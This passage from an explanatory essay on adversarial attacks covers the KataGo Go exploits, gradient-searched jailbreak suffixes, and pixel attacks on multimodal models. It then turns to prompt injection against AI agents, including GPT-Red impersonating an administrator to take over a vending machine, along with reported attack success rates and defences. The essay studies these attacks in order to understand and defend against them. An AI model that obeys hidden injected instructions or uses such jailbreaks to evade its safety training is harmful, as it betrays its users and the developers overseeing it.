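All the adversaries in the table won by capturing rings, though the rings varied in size and in the stones inside them. People find these differences unimportant, but a program that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed on another. Another adversary won differently, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

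The defences did make attacks harder. The program that went through nine rounds beat every earlier adversary. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of that program's computing power, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against fixed attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing power needed to find them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find the attacks with less computing power.

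The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a player who builds such rings, and so may never learn to judge them. If so, KataGo had the same problem as an image classifier tested on pictures from one source, because its opponents also all came from one source.

### Optimised inputs to language models

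Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a computer could find jailbreaks by searching for text that, when added to a request, made a model comply. Much of this text looked like gibberish. Some of it, found using openly available models, also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers didn't have.

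The same year, a team led by Nicholas Carlini found that the automatic text attacks then available often failed even when a successful input existed. Attacks using images were much easier. If a model accepted pictures as well as text, slight changes to a picture's pixels could make it produce text that its safety training should have prevented. The likely reason is that pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, which is also the difference that separated photographs from spam.

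Automatic text search has not become the main threat. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note in *GPT-Red* (2026) that it often requires access to the model's weights, takes many queries, and transfers poorly to new models and settings. Readable attacks have become more important because language models now work as agents that read e-mail, browse websites and run programs. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

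### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can make many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

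An attack's success depends on the setting as well as the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

Newer models resist attacks much better. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers had 15 attempts, and The Decoder reports that their success rate fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. In 129 scenarios with Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be about 2%.

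Part of the improvement comes from training against attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections against other models while training those models to resist. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting and completing their original task. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

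Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had run with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in far more of these scenarios than the human competitors had. It succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, and none of the competitors' original attacks worked on that model. But on the hardest attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted only about half to 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

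TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content than when someone typed them into the chat. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6.

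Developers changed the size, training and safeguards of their models together, so these gains don't show that scale alone makes models robust. Wallace and colleagues partly separated these factors in an experiment with GPT-Red's training method. They trained copies of one small model against different attackers, and the copy whose attacker kept learning became the most robust. The Go results also count against relying on scale, since KataGo played far above human level and still lost.

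Longer reasoning seems to help, as more search helped KataGo. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Wojciech Zaremba, the second author of the 2013 paper, reported that many attacks failed more often when a model had more time to reason before answering, though there were important exceptions.

Added safeguards have a mixed record. In the graphical interface test, they reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that check the model's activations for signs of cyberattacks, but the 91.5% figure for Astra reflects refusals by the model itself. Attackers who know about a detector for malicious text can adapt to it, as they could with the early image defences. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agents, automates this by rewording its attacks until they get past the defence. The two defences that held up best restrict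 where an agent may get the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise attacks, so a web page, for instance, can't supply the address for an e-mail.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Results since then are consistent with this, although the best models have become much harder to attack.

### One effect or several

Hidden instructions in an e-mail have little in common with a bus that a network mistakes for an ostrich, and Gilmer and colleagues give this sceptical view some support. They use Goodfellow's broad definition of adversarial examples, under which even camouflage that fools a soldier could count. They also regard adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Two failures can both fit such a broad definition without having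 the same cause.

The perturbed pictures of 2023 clearly show the same effect as those of 2013, and researchers found them by the same kind of search over pixels. The only new element is that the model's output is text. Zou's optimised text is closely related, because researchers found it by a similar search and it transferred between models. However, the text is plainly visible to a reader.

The Go attack has less in common with the 2013 discovery, although Wang and colleagues name adversarial examples as their inspiration. Nobody altered an input, and the ring is plainly visible on the board, so the linear explanation, in which thousands of tiny changes add up, doesn't apply. KataGo seems to lack a concept that beginners grasp easily, whereas an ordinary image classifier uses patterns that people can barely detect, if at all. But training tested both systems on too narrow a range of cases,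 and a deliberate search found what the training had missed.

Prompt injections in readable text differ even more from the original adversarial examples. Many of GPT-Red's attacks misrepresent where an instruction comes from. It took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office by posing as a trusted administrator, a trick that might also work on a human shopkeeper. In such attacks, the model interprets the words correctly but follows instructions from the wrong source. They resemble the attacks on spam filters in 2004 more than the altered photographs of 2013, because the attacker has a message to get through and doesn't care whether it looks like a harmless original.

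The safety argument of 2016 requires only that a system has errors and that something searching for them can reach them, whether or not the errors have a common cause. The Go experiments are better evidence for this than altered photographs, because the adversary reached KataGo's errors by playing legal moves. But they don't show that training would lead a robot to exploit its own reward network, since Wang and colleagues built their adversary specifically to exploit KataGo.

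If one defence made a model resist both altered pictures and hidden instructions, that would suggest the two attacks share a cause. The lack of such a defence is only weak evidence that they don't. In Go, the attacks that use rings of stones almost certainly exploit a single weakness, but training KataGo against one kind of ring still left it vulnerable to the next.
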